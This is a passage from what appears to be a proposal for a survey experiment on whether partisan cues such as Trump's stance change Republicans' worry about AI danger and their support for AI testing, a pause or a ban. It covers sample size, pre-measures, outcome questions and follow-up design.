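An experiment with seven groups in each of two parties would require about 22,000 people. Researchers could reduce this number by asking everyone how worried they are before they read anything, then adjusting for existing differences. If the answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7, the experiment would need about 11,200 people, slightly fewer than took part in Skytte's experiments.

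After participants receive the message, researchers should ask whether they believe in the danger and, separately, whether they support each of testing, a pause and a ban, because arguments about AI have tended to change beliefs more than policy preferences. Participants should also rank AI against other issues. Repeating all the questions a month later would show whether the effects last, and some participants could receive the message every week in the meantime.

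The experiment would have been more informative before September 2026. Many Republicans now know Trump's position, so they may think of him even when they read an unsigned dismissal, and adding his name would then seem to have little effect. Researchers can ask participants beforehand what they believe Trump thinks about AI and analyse separately those who don't know. But these people probably follow politics less closely, so the results might not apply to the attentive Republicans who heard about the posts first.
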